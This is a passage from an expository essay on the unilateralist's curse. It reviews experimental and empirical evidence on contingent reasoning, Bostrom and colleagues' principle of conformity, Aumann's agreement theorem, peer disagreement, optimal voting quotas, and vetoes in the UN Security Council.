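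An actor also needs to know how reliable the others are compared with itself. If it has much better evidence than they do, their holding back should hardly affect its decision. Sometimes an actor does have much better evidence, but an overconfident actor would think so too, and a group whose members all believe this about themselves will behave much like a group of naive actors. Shared errors also matter, because nineteen refusals based on the same mistake provide little more evidence than one.

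The hardest thing to know is how the others decide. If they are naive, and act whenever their own estimate is favourable, their inaction is strong evidence against the step. If they are cautious, it is weak evidence, since they would often have held back even if they thought the step was a good idea. An actor that treats cautious people as naive therefore discounts the step's value too much, because it takes their higher thresholds for unfavourable estimates.

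In the bell-curve model with four actors, the right threshold is 1 if everyone uses it. If three of the actors are naive, the right threshold for the fourth is about 2.5. If all four are careful but each believes the other three are naive, they all use 2.5 and miss about three quarters of the steps worth +1. They would miss 6 per cent if they understood each other and used 1. The same misunderstanding is even worse in the two-signal model. Each of the fifteen scientists believes that the other fourteen would publish on any good signal, so none of them ever publishes, even if all fifteen have good signals.

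People may already hold back for other reasons, such as fear of blame, a regulator's possible objection, or a profession's disapproval of acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle would worsen a group's existing bias against acting alone. An actor should therefore consider how much these pressures already restrain people before adding more caution to allow for the curse.

An actor can also expect too much of its own restraint. If all four actors in a group are naive, the probability that someone takes a step worth −1 is 50 per cent. If one of them uses the right threshold instead, the probability falls only to about 40 per cent. The remedy works well when nearly everyone uses it and knows that the others do, which is difficult to achieve when the actors can't communicate.

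### Do people reason this way?

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do these calculations, because humans have limited computing power and real decisions seldom involve values that anyone can measure on a single scale. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful, and cites experiments on juries and data from oil auctions.

A jury that must be unanimous resembles a unilateralist situation in reverse, because any juror can block a conviction. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and if they do, the defendant is probably guilty. A juror who reasons like this may vote to convict even when her own evidence points to innocence. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested this with groups of three and six people. When conviction required unanimity, a large share of them voted for the equivalent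 of conviction against their own evidence. The theory also predicts that unanimous juries will convict more innocent defendants than juries that decide by majority, but in the experiment they convicted fewer.

This looks like evidence that people can condition on being decisive, but some may vote to convict because a single vote to acquit settles the case under unanimity, and they don't want to be the one who settles it. Lewis and colleagues found the same dislike of sole responsibility in their experiments on the curse. Later work on juries is also mixed. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, found that in several versions of the jury game many participants voted as if they had conditioned on being decisive, but in another version they largely failed to.

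Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment that removes most of these ambiguities. A participant and two computers vote on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, and the participant wins $2 if the majority is right. The participant knows how many balls are red and how many are blue, but doesn't see the drawn ball. The computers see it. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with a probability the participant knows.

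The computers can disagree only if the ball is blue, and the participant's vote matters only if they disagree. The participant should therefore always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. If the ball is red, the two computers will outvote the participant, so a mistaken blue vote doesn't change the result. The participant can work this out without guessing the others' strategies or doing difficult arithmetic.

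Most people still got it wrong. In Esponda and Vespa's 2012 working paper, 19 per cent of participants who got no feedback had worked out the answer by the fortieth round, compared with 47 per cent of those who saw the result of every round. Most of the others voted for the more common colour, or for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose. Two questions that hinted at the idea of being decisive helped hardly anyone. After reading a full explanation of the right answer, 57 per cent of those without feedback and 62 per cent of those with it voted correctly in all the remaining rounds.

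Esponda and Vespa then let a new group of participants see the computers' votes before casting their own. Now 78 per cent chose correctly when the computers disagreed, so they evidently understood what the disagreement meant. But after 93 rounds of practice, only 21 per cent of the same people gave the right advice to someone who couldn't see the computers' votes. People find it much harder to learn from what others would have done in the one case that matters than from what others have actually done.

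This is a problem for a remedy whose main attraction is that it needs no communication, because the remedy relies on the kind of hypothetical inference that people find hard. It also suggests that an actor may respond sensibly when it sees others hold back, even if it would not have considered that possibility on its own.

Knowing the other side's strategy isn't enough either. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews an auction experiment by Ivanov, Levin and Niederle in which participants bid against a computer that used their own earlier bids. They could hardly have been mistaken about how their opponent behaved, yet many overbid about as much as before.

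Another experiment suggests that uncertainty itself is part of the difficulty. A company is equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner, and is worth 50 per cent more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any price that covers it. An offer of 120 always succeeds, but leaves the buyer with a gain of 60 or a loss of 90. An offer of 20 buys only the lower-value company, for a gain of 10. Niederle and Vespa report that about 20 per cent of participants chose the best price given their attitude to risk. In *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) also tried a version in which both companies existed and the buyer made the same offer for each. The calculation was the same, but the share of correct choices more than doubled. With one company of unknown value, the advice that participants wrote for others often mentioned the possible gain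 and left out the possible loss, and an enthusiast for a risky step might well do the same.

### Experience and its limits

Auction experiments can test whether people do better with practice and with money at stake. In the experiments covered by Kagel and Levin's survey, bidders took part in a series of auctions and saw all the bids, estimates and profits after each one. Novices made a profit in only 17 per cent of the early auctions, and 40 per cent of them went bankrupt. They lost $2.57 on average, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Professionals from the construction industry also suffered the winner's curse in the laboratory.

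Bidders who had been through at least one earlier experiment did better, but only in small groups. With three or four bidders, they earned an average of $4.32 per auction. With six or seven, the same people lost an average of $0.54, although equilibrium bidding would have earned them $4.82. In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1986) conclude that experienced bidders responded to the competition but failed to adjust their valuation of the item for the larger number of rivals.

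That pattern is worrying because, in the unilateralist's curse, the right threshold for acting also rises with the number of actors. Someone who developed a habit of caution in a small group will not be cautious enough in a large one.

The most encouraging evidence comes from the oil industry. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, studied 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970. They used production records up to 1991 to compare the companies' bids with what the oil and gas turned out to be worth. In 1982 dollars, the average tract was worth $10.5 million after royalties and drilling costs, and the average winning bid was $6.2 million.

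The companies' margins were about the same on tracts with more potential bidders as on tracts with fewer. If the companies had ignored the winner's curse, their margins should have been much lower on the tracts with more. Hendricks and colleagues also tested a model in which companies ignore what winning implies about their estimates, and the data ruled it out. They did find some overbidding on the less competitive tracts, whose value the companies seem to have overestimated.

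The oil companies had several advantages that help explain why they succeeded where students and builders failed. They had staff to analyse surveys and scouts to watch which rivals were exploring an area, so they had some idea of the competition. They bid on hundreds of tracts, and within a few years of winning one they knew whether it held any oil. They also paid for their own mistakes. The study can't show which of these advantages mattered most, or whether the companies reasoned about being the highest bidder or just learned from losses to bid less. But a state considering whether to cool the planet, or a laboratory with one dangerous discovery, has hardly any of these advantages. Such an actor may face the decision once, never learn who else considered it, and make a mistake that mostly harms others.

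For decisions like that, rewording the question may help more than hoping that actors will work it out for themselves. Esponda and Vespa, in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, found that several classic mistakes, including overbidding in auctions, come largely from people failing to focus on the situations in which their choice matters. One of their tasks was a simpler version of the vote with two computers. According to Niederle and Vespa, about 15 per cent of participants chose correctly. When the instructions explained that the participant's vote would count only if the computers disagreed, the figure rose to 54 per cent, although the rules and odds were the same.

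A government could likewise ask its advisers to suppose that every other state able to take the step has studied it and declined, and then to decide whether going ahead would still be right. This would take almost no effort and would probably prevent some mistakes. But 46 per cent of the participants still chose wrongly, in a task with only two other voters whose rules they knew exactly. The advisers would have to guess how many other states had really considered the step, and how cautious those states had already been.

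## Should an actor defer to others who hold back?

An actor that can't work out what the others' restraint implies could adopt a policy of deferring to them. This is the idea behind the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues propose for anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation. Under this principle, the actor should reduce its likelihood of taking or blocking the step alone to a level that "ex ante would be expected to lift the curse", meaning expected before anyone knows how the particular case will turn out. A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, the curse no longer leads to too many or too few steps being taken.

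The argument for the principle has four premises:

1. The actors all want the common good, but each has only a fallible estimate of what the step would do for it.
2. If each follows its own estimate, the most favourable one decides, and the group takes too many harmful steps.
3. With the same evidence, the group would do better on average under some policy that makes its members less ready to act alone.
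4. An actor that wants the common good has reason to follow a policy that would do better if everyone followed it.

Real actors share a goal only in some cases. When they do, the claims about how the group performs follow from arithmetic. The last premise is easier to doubt, because a policy that works well when everyone follows it may work badly for one actor when others don't.

Under the principle, each actor should be less likely to act, but should not always abstain. With five actors and bell-curve errors, the best threshold for acting is an estimated value of about 1.13. An actor using it takes 45 per cent of steps worth +1 and 1.7 per cent of steps worth −1, compared with 84 and 16 per cent for a naive actor. The group still takes 95 per cent of the steps worth +1, because only one of the five has to clear the threshold. If all five always abstained, they would violate the principle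 too, because they would miss every good step.

The principle sets how ready an actor should be to act, so an actor that already holds back enough doesn't need to change. In practice, few people could say how much they already hold back, especially if they conform by instinct, as the blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests they may.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to comply. An actor can discuss the step with the others, change its own estimate because they disagree, or keep its estimate and leave the decision to the group or to a rule.

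### Collective deliberation

If the actors share their data and reasoning, the optimist may discover what it overlooked. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, considers ten groups that each misjudge difficult proposals 10 per cent of the time. The chance that none of them launches a harmful campaign is about 35 per cent. If internal and outside critics reduced the error rate to 3 per cent, that chance would rise to about 74 per cent, though the benefit of the critics is assumed. The essay also recommends asking whether others have already thought of the idea and, if so, why nobody has acted on it.

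Groups that still disagree may be able to bargain. In another of the essay's examples, one group wants to start a movement for AI rights, another wants to lobby Congress, and each thinks the other's plan would interfere with its own. Both prefer a patient, technocratic approach to running both campaigns at once, so they can compromise on that approach.

Armstrong thinks states would handle geoengineering in much the same way, through long, tedious negotiations in which they would inevitably share information and estimates. If so, existing diplomacy would provide much of the remedy, even if no one involved had heard of the curse.

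But deliberation takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. In some cases the disputed step is disclosure itself. Suppose a laboratory has discovered how to make a virus spread through the air, and wants to know whether other laboratories have found the same thing and kept quiet. It can't explain the question to them without revealing the discovery. It can safely consult people who already know, but they are likely to be its own researchers, who probably share its errors.

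Discussion can also fail when everyone has all the facts. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree about a project's net value after they have been thoroughly briefed and have deliberated together.

### Epistemic deference and Aumann's theorem

*Epistemic deference* means changing one's belief because others disagree. The threshold for action in the previous section is one form of it and doesn't require actors to communicate. When actors know each other's opinions, a theorem suggests that they shouldn't disagree.

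*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers two people who start with the same *prior*, meaning the same probabilities before either gets any private information. Each then learns something different and updates correctly. If their resulting probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

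The proof is short. Let $A$ be the event in question, for example that the step is harmful, and let $C$ be the most specific event that is common knowledge between the two. From the first person's point of view, $C$ divides into separate pieces $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, one for each body of information she might have. Because it is common knowledge that her probability for $A$ is $q_1$, it must be $q_1$ in every piece:

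$$\Pr(A \cap C_j) = q_1 \Pr(C_j).$$

Adding up the pieces gives $\Pr(A \cap C) = q_1 \Pr(C)$. The second person divides $C$ into different pieces, but the same reasoning gives $\Pr(A \cap C) = q_2 \Pr(C)$. Therefore $q_1 = q_2$.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it once. One gets heads and the other gets tails. If they started out thinking every bias equally likely, the first now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's result, and both move to 1/2.

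Reaching agreement is harder if neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin. Someone with three heads in four tosses also arrives at 2/3, so the number alone doesn't reveal how much evidence is behind it. The two may then have to exchange revised probabilities several times before they agree. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but the coin example shows that one exchange may not be enough to extract that knowledge.

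If all actors came to the same estimate, the curse would disappear, because they would behave like a single actor. They could still be wrong, even if their combined evidence was enough to find the right answer. Suppose a step is safe only if two tests give matching results, and two laboratories have each run one. If each result is equally likely to be positive or negative, both laboratories will put the chance of safety at 50 per cent, whatever they found. They would learn nothing by comparing these estimates, but they could settle the question by comparing their results. Actors who can share their data should therefore do so, and not just compare conclusions.

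The theorem's most controversial assumption is the common prior. Aumann attributes the main defence to John Harsanyi, who argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. But people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, and Aumann admitted that the theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists allow tastes to differ between people but not prior probabilities, and argues that an assumption that rules out public disagreement will miss important features of the world.

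Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that people may disagree because a different assumption of Aumann's proof fails. The proof requires it to be common knowledge that people have a common prior, update on it correctly, learn only truths, and know that they know whatever they know. Lederman constructs cases in which all four conditions hold and the people know each other's probabilities, but they still disagree because one of the conditions isn't common knowledge. Two states' climate institutes could be in this position if they used the same prior but neither was sure that the other did.

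These objections make the theorem a poor guide to what real actors will do. An optimist and those who disagree can each reasonably attribute the disagreement to different priors or to bias on the other side, so these explanations alone give neither side a reason to trust its own estimate more.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers have studied how much a person should change their view when a *peer*, someone equally likely to judge the question correctly, disagrees. In a case devised by David Christensen, two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, and neither is more tired or drunk. Christensen argues that each should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

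According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), this *equal weight view* combines three claims: a peer's disagreement is a reason to think you are mistaken; this reason is as strong as the one your own opinion gives you to think you are right; and you may discount the peer's opinion only for reasons independent of the disagreement. The third claim matters most for the curse, because without it an optimistic state could grant that the other nineteen are usually as reliable as itself, but conclude from their opposition to the spraying that they have misjudged this case. Disagreement would never restrain anyone if every optimist could reason this way.

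Defenders of the opposite, *steadfast* view argue that a person may sometimes keep a belief unchanged when others disagree. Peter van Inwagen appeals to private evidence, such as an insight one can't communicate. Richard Feldman replies with an example in which two people look out on the same courtyard, and one seems to see the dean there while the other sees nobody. Each has an experience the other can't share, but this favours neither, so both should become less confident. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that a peer's belief is only a proxy for the evidence behind it, so someone who already has that evidence would count it twice by also giving weight to the belief. This worry is reasonable when two people have read the same report, but it is much weaker in the unilateralist's curse, where the others' estimates usually reflect evidence that the optimist lacks.

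The equal weight view therefore seems the better guide here, as long as the others have formed their own opinions. But actors who accept it may still disagree, and they still have to decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can suspend judgement about a claim but not about an action, because a doctor who keeps deliberating about surgery is in effect choosing not to operate. A state that remains undecided about spraying likewise holds back.

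### "Comply in action, defy in thought"

Under *moral deference*, an actor keeps its own belief but lets the group or a rule decide whether to act on it. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". The name can mislead, because philosophers usually use it for adopting someone else's moral beliefs, which Bostrom and colleagues' version doesn't require. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* notes that people find deference of the usual kind suspicious in a way that they don't find deference to experts on other subjects.

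People who defer only in their actions also keep their separate views for the group's next decision. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay critical of the principle, recommends that people "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", because agreement is more informative when people have formed their views separately.

The simplest norm that Bostrom and colleagues consider leaves the decision to the tallest person able to take the step. She acts if her estimate of the step's value is positive, and everyone else holds back. The norm is deliberately silly, but it removes the group-level bias. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest person's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The norm doesn't correct her errors, though, so the group's decision will reflect any bias she has.

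Bostrom and colleagues compare how well several policies work for a group of five. The table gives exact results for their bell-curve model. The average gain assumes that steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common.

| How the five decide | Step worth −1 taken | Step worth +1 missed | Average gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | almost never | 0.21 |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% | 0.34 |
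| Each uses the best threshold | 8% | 5% | 0.43 |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Pool all the estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.49 |
| Perfect knowledge | never | never | 0.50 |

Letting one arbitrarily chosen person decide achieves almost half of the possible improvement over naive action. The best threshold does better but requires actors to know a lot about each other, and it did worse than one person deciding alone in the two-signal model of the fifteen scientists. A majority vote performs well in both models.

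The vote has a further advantage when errors have fat tails, because one wild estimate counts as only one vote. With the fat-tailed errors used earlier, five naive actors take a step worth −10 about 2.4 per cent of the time. This falls to 0.5 per cent if the tallest actor decides. If the five average their estimates, it is about 0.1 per cent, because a single enormous error can still pull the average above zero. With a majority vote, it is about one in a million. All of this assumes that the actors' errors are independent.

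### Norms that people might accept

Nobody is likely to adopt the rule about height, so Bostrom and colleagues propose three more realistic norms. The first is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear if everyone did so. These institutions are already widely accepted and can make individual caution unnecessary. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. She should pass it on despite her doubts, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find such dangers.

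The norm helps little where no suitable institution exists. In the 1920s, as Armstrong notes, governments weren't equipped to regulate pollution efficiently, so nothing stopped the designer of leaded petrol from making a dangerous product. National laws can also recreate the problem between countries. Even if every scientist obeys the law, the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to permit it.

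Where institutions fall short, the actors can create a procedure. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. Bostrom and colleagues' second norm tells actors to promote a majority vote among those able to take the step, to accept the result, and to encourage others to accept it. (Who should vote, and how many should have to agree, are separate questions.)

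If the actors can't communicate, they can follow the third norm, under which each imagines the vote and takes the step if and only if it judges that a majority would be in favour. Read literally, this norm requires even an actor that thinks the step harmful to take it if it expects the others to approve.

An imagined vote is as good as a real one if the actor predicts the others' votes perfectly, but an actor that overestimates how many agree with it will expect to win votes that it would lose. Bostrom and colleagues think the norm would still help somewhat, provided that the optimists realise they are optimists, but this condition is demanding. An actor that has no evidence except its own estimate of +0.5, and thinks good and bad steps are equally common, should expect the true value to be positive and most of the others to have noticed this. It will therefore predict a majority in favour.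 A group of five such actors would behave exactly like naive ones and take 58 per cent of the steps worth −1.

Knowing something about the others' views helps a lot. If each actor's guess at the median estimate fell halfway between the true median and its own estimate, the five would take about 20 per cent of the steps worth −1, compared with 3 per cent after a real vote. The imagined vote is therefore useful mainly to actors with outside evidence of what the others think, such as their public statements or past decisions. An actor without such evidence would do better to assume that its own choice is decisive, because it then takes the others' refusal as given and doesn't have to predict it.

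### When others ignore the norm

These norms work best if everyone follows them. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it may be unfair to let the fifth influence the others without giving up any authority itself, and that excluding it from the vote might encourage nations to comply.

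The four nations' restraint is still worthwhile. If the fifth acts whenever its own estimate is positive, the probability that someone takes a step worth −1 is 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if all five comply and 58 per cent if all five act on their own estimates. Excluding the fifth from the vote does not change the 17 per cent figure if the project still needs three votes, because the fifth goes ahead anyway whenever it would have voted yes.

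Even one cautious nation among four naive ones lowers the risk a little. That nation gives up almost nothing by holding back, because the other four would miss fewer than one in a thousand steps worth +1.

However, a particular norm may stop being useful when others ignore it. If you are the tallest but the others ignore the rule that the tallest decides, following your own estimate makes you just another naive actor, so you should raise your threshold for acting instead. The doubtful premise in the argument for conformity is therefore fairly plausible for caution in general, but less so for any specific rule about who decides.

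Bostrom and colleagues don't tie these norms to one moral theory. A *rule consequentialist*, who holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, could regard a norm against acting alone as a moral principle in its own right. Breaking it would then be wrong even if the step turned out well. Others, including many who reject consequentialism, could hold that an actor has moral reason to take a step only if it serves the common good, and use the norm as a guide to which steps do. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz justified authority in a similar way, arguing that a person should accept a directive if doing so makes her more likely to act on the reasons that already apply to her. Used as a guide, the norm allows exceptions, so an actor with good evidence that it is better informed than the others might be right to depart from it.

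## How many should have to agree, and what does a veto cost?

A group that decides by vote still has to choose its *quota*, the number of actors who must approve the step. If the quota is one, any actor can go ahead alone, and the group is exposed to the curse. If the quota is the whole group, every actor has a *veto*, the power to block the step alone. A majority vote lies between these extremes.

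The table gives the probability of each kind of mistake when five actors with bell-curve errors each vote for the step if their own estimate is positive.

| Approvals needed | Step worth −1 taken | Step worth +1 missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% |

Requiring a second approval brings the largest improvement. It prevents more than two thirds of the harmful steps the group would otherwise take, and the group still misses only about three good steps in a thousand. The group doesn't need a formal vote, because an actor only has to find one other that agrees. The 18 per cent figure already allows for an actor asking all four others, but not for the possibility that the one who agrees shares its mistake.

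Requiring a fifth approval is a poor trade-off by comparison. It lowers the chance of a harmful step from 0.3 to 0.01 per cent but raises the share of good steps the group misses from 18 to 58 per cent.

### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists studied this trade-off in the 1980s, before the curse had a name. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *polyarchy*, such as a market, any firm can take up a project, even if another firm has turned it down. In a *hierarchy*, such as a government department, a project needs approval from a lower office and then from a higher one. With two firms or two offices, the quota is one approval in the polyarchy and two in the hierarchy, so the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

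The two systems treat a project differently only if it gets one yes and one no. As the working-paper version, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), points out, the choice between them therefore depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth having on average. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are good, $G$ the gain from a good one and $L$ the loss from a bad one. If a reviewer approves good projects with probability $p_1$ and bad ones with probability $p_2$, the polyarchy's advantage per proposal is

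$$2\pi G\,p_1(1-p_1) - 2(1-\pi)L\,p_2(1-p_2).$$

If good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, letting people go ahead alone has a net benefit when a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one. It therefore makes most sense where individuals are already too cautious.

### The best quota

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size with any quota. If each of $n$ members approves a step with probability $p$, a committee with quota $k$ takes it with probability

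$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

To find the best quota, ask for each number of approvals whether a step with exactly that many is worth taking. Suppose each member judges correctly with probability $p$, whether the step is good or bad. A step with $j$ approvals out of $n$ is then worth taking if

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{2j-n} \geq \beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-\pi)L}{\pi G}.$$

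The number $\beta$ combines how common harmful proposals are with how much harm they do. It is 1 if proposals have zero net value on average. It is 9 if nine in ten proposals are harmful and the harms and benefits are the same size, or if half are harmful but the harm is nine times as large as the benefit.

The next table gives the best quota for five actors. Each actor is right 84 per cent of the time in the second column, as in the bell-curve example, and 60 per cent of the time in the third.

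| Best quota | Range of β, actors right 84% of the time | Range of β, actors right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 to 0.007 | 0.13 to 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.007 to 0.19 | 0.30 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.19 to 5.3 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.3 to 149 | 1.5 to 3.4 |
| 5 | 149 to about 4,200 | 3.4 to 7.6 |
| Refuse every step | above 4,200 | above 7.6 |

For fairly accurate actors, a simple majority is best over a wide range of $\beta$, and giving everyone a veto is justified only when $\beta$ reaches about 150. Less accurate actors need stricter rules at much lower values. If $\beta$ is 4, they should require unanimity, and if it is 8, they should refuse even a step that all five favour, because their agreement isn't strong enough evidence. Novel and dangerous steps may well call for such strict rules, since the danger makes $\beta$ large and the novelty makes the actors inaccurate.

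The condition also implies that a group with independent errors should look at the margin of yes votes over no votes, $2j-n$, not the share of yes votes. If $\beta$ is 150 and the actors are right 84 per cent of the time, the margin has to be just over three votes, whatever the size of the group. Five actors can reach that margin only if they vote unanimously, but twenty can reach it with twelve votes to eight. Requiring all twenty states to consent would therefore be far too strict, even for a step this risky.

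Shared errors weaken that conclusion. If $\beta$ is 9, twenty states with independent errors need eleven approvals, but if their errors have a correlation of one half, they need sixteen. Sixteen of twenty is close to the three-quarters majority the economist Martin Weitzman proposed for solar geoengineering, though he had other reasons for it.

Quotas also take time and effort to run. In Sah and Stiglitz's committees, every member has to evaluate every proposal. In a hierarchy, the higher office sees only what the lower one has passed, which saves effort but takes longer because the reviews happen one after another. Any quota above one requires the actors to find out what the others have decided. Acting alone requires no communication, which helps explain why it happens by default when nobody has set up a procedure.

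### The curse with the sign reversed

When every actor has a veto, the danger is that a single pessimist will block a good step. Suppose the true value $V^{\ast}$ is positive. An actor that relies on its own estimate will wrongly block the step if its error is below $-V^{\ast}$, which happens with probability $F(-V^{\ast})$. The probability that at least one of $N$ actors blocks it is

$$1 - \left[1 - F(-V^{\ast})\right]^N.$$

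Bostrom and colleagues describe wrongful blocking and mistaken action as formally equivalent, "with merely the sign reversed". Adding veto-holders therefore makes wrongful blocking more likely, just as adding actors makes harmful action more likely when anyone can go ahead alone.

A veto has a practical advantage because a group can vote again on a good step it has blocked, but can't take back an irreversible one. If five veto-holders vote four times on a step worth +1, making new, independent estimates each time, the probability that they block it every time is only 11 per cent. Real veto-holders seldom make fresh estimates, though, and some good steps can't wait.

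The League of Nations gave every member of its Council a veto, which led to gridlock, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the research organisation Security Council Report. When governments designed the United Nations in 1945, they limited the veto to the Security Council's five permanent members: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. In the bell-curve model, if each of the fifteen members of today's Council could veto a resolution worth +1, at least one would do so 93 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if only five could.

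The model leaves out the founders' reason for the remaining vetoes, which is that the great powers would not have joined without them. The League had already suffered from the absence of the United States. Enforcing a resolution could also involve the permanent members' armed forces. When smaller states objected at the founding conference, the American senator Tom Connally told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up a copy of the draft. The veto is now almost impossible to remove, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

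The five permanent members had cast 320 vetoes and blocked 265 proposals by 7 April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of the vetoes, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. Since there were only 55 more vetoes than blocked proposals, more than three quarters of those proposals must have drawn only one veto. The count understates the veto's effect because it leaves out resolutions that sponsors abandoned when they expected a veto.

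A veto protects whatever will happen if the group does nothing, which may itself be harmful. Vetoes in the UN Security Council have blocked several resolutions calling for a ceasefire in Gaza (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026). Or suppose one of the twenty states is already spraying, and the others have agreed that any change of policy needs unanimous consent. The spraying state could then veto a decision to stop.

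### Vetoes by mistake and vetoes for gain

A veto is an example of the unilateralist's curse only if the country casting it wants the common good but misjudges the proposal. The country may instead be protecting its own interests or seeking concessions in return for its consent.

Suppose a step is worth 10 to each of five states and needs the approval of all five. The last state to sign could demand almost 40 from the other four, and they would still be slightly better off than without the step. If several states hold out for such a payment, the step may fail even though all five know it is good. More research or discussion of its merits won't help, because nobody has misjudged it. Lowering the quota to four helps, because four states can then go ahead if one holds out. It also reduces honest mistakes, so a quota slightly below unanimity is attractive whether the group's problem is holdouts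 or mistakes.

In public, permanent members usually justify their vetoes by appealing to the common good. Bostrom and colleagues mention that in 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, saying the resolution would obstruct peace talks. In April 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on unblocking the Strait of Hormuz. The Russian ambassador said the resolution would set "a dangerous precedent for international law", according to Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). In the 1970s and 1980s, France, the United Kingdom and the United States argued that punishing South Africa would be counterproductive to ending apartheid. They also had strong economic ties with South Africa, as Security Council Report points out.

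Any of these arguments could have been sincere, but the pattern looks more like conflicting interests than independent errors. Vetoes blocked only 10 draft resolutions in the 1990s, when relations between the five permanent members were good, and 37 between 2015 and 2024. The number of veto-holders was the same in both periods, and it is hard to believe that their judgement had become so much worse. France and the United Kingdom, which are presumably as capable of error as the others, have not cast a veto since 1990, while Russia has voted against all eighteen of the draft resolutions on Syria that have been vetoed since 2011. This isn't conclusive, because a government can be honestly wrong many times, and sponsors sometimes put a resolution to a vote knowing that it will fail.

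The early vetoes on new members fit the curse especially poorly. The Soviet Union cast 51 of the 60 vetoes on applications to join the UN. The Catalan newspaper Ara describes them as retaliation for the UN's failure to recognise the Soviet republics, while Security Council Report attributes them to Soviet concern about a pro-Western majority in the General Assembly. On either account, the Soviet Union was trying to gain or keep influence, not misjudging whether the applicants would be good members.

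Since 2022, the General Assembly has normally held a debate after each veto, which at least obliges the vetoing country to explain itself in front of the other members. On 1 October 2026 it discussed Russia and China's veto of a proposal to renew a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The proposal had received eleven votes in favour and two abstentions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia said the resolution underlying the sanctions had expired, while Western envoys accused both countries of shielding Iran. A debate can expose a bad argument, and so may correct an honest mistake, but it gives a country that is protecting an ally little reason to change its vote.

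### Why unanimous juries may convict the innocent

Veto-holders who share a goal and want nothing in return can still undermine a unanimity rule, because the quota affects how they vote. The quota also affects decisions when one approval is enough. In the 1985 version of their paper, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose their own standards, and the firms in a polyarchy became stricter than the offices in a hierarchy because each firm knew that others had already rejected some of the projects it saw. In one example with equal stakes, the polyarchy then did better when most proposals were bad, which is the opposite of the result for reviewers with fixed standards.

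Requiring unanimity gives voters a reason to become less strict. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied this to juries. They showed that requiring a unanimous verdict can make it common both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, although people often assume that it protects innocent defendants while acquitting more guilty ones. They also showed that under this rule a larger jury may convict more innocent people than a smaller one.

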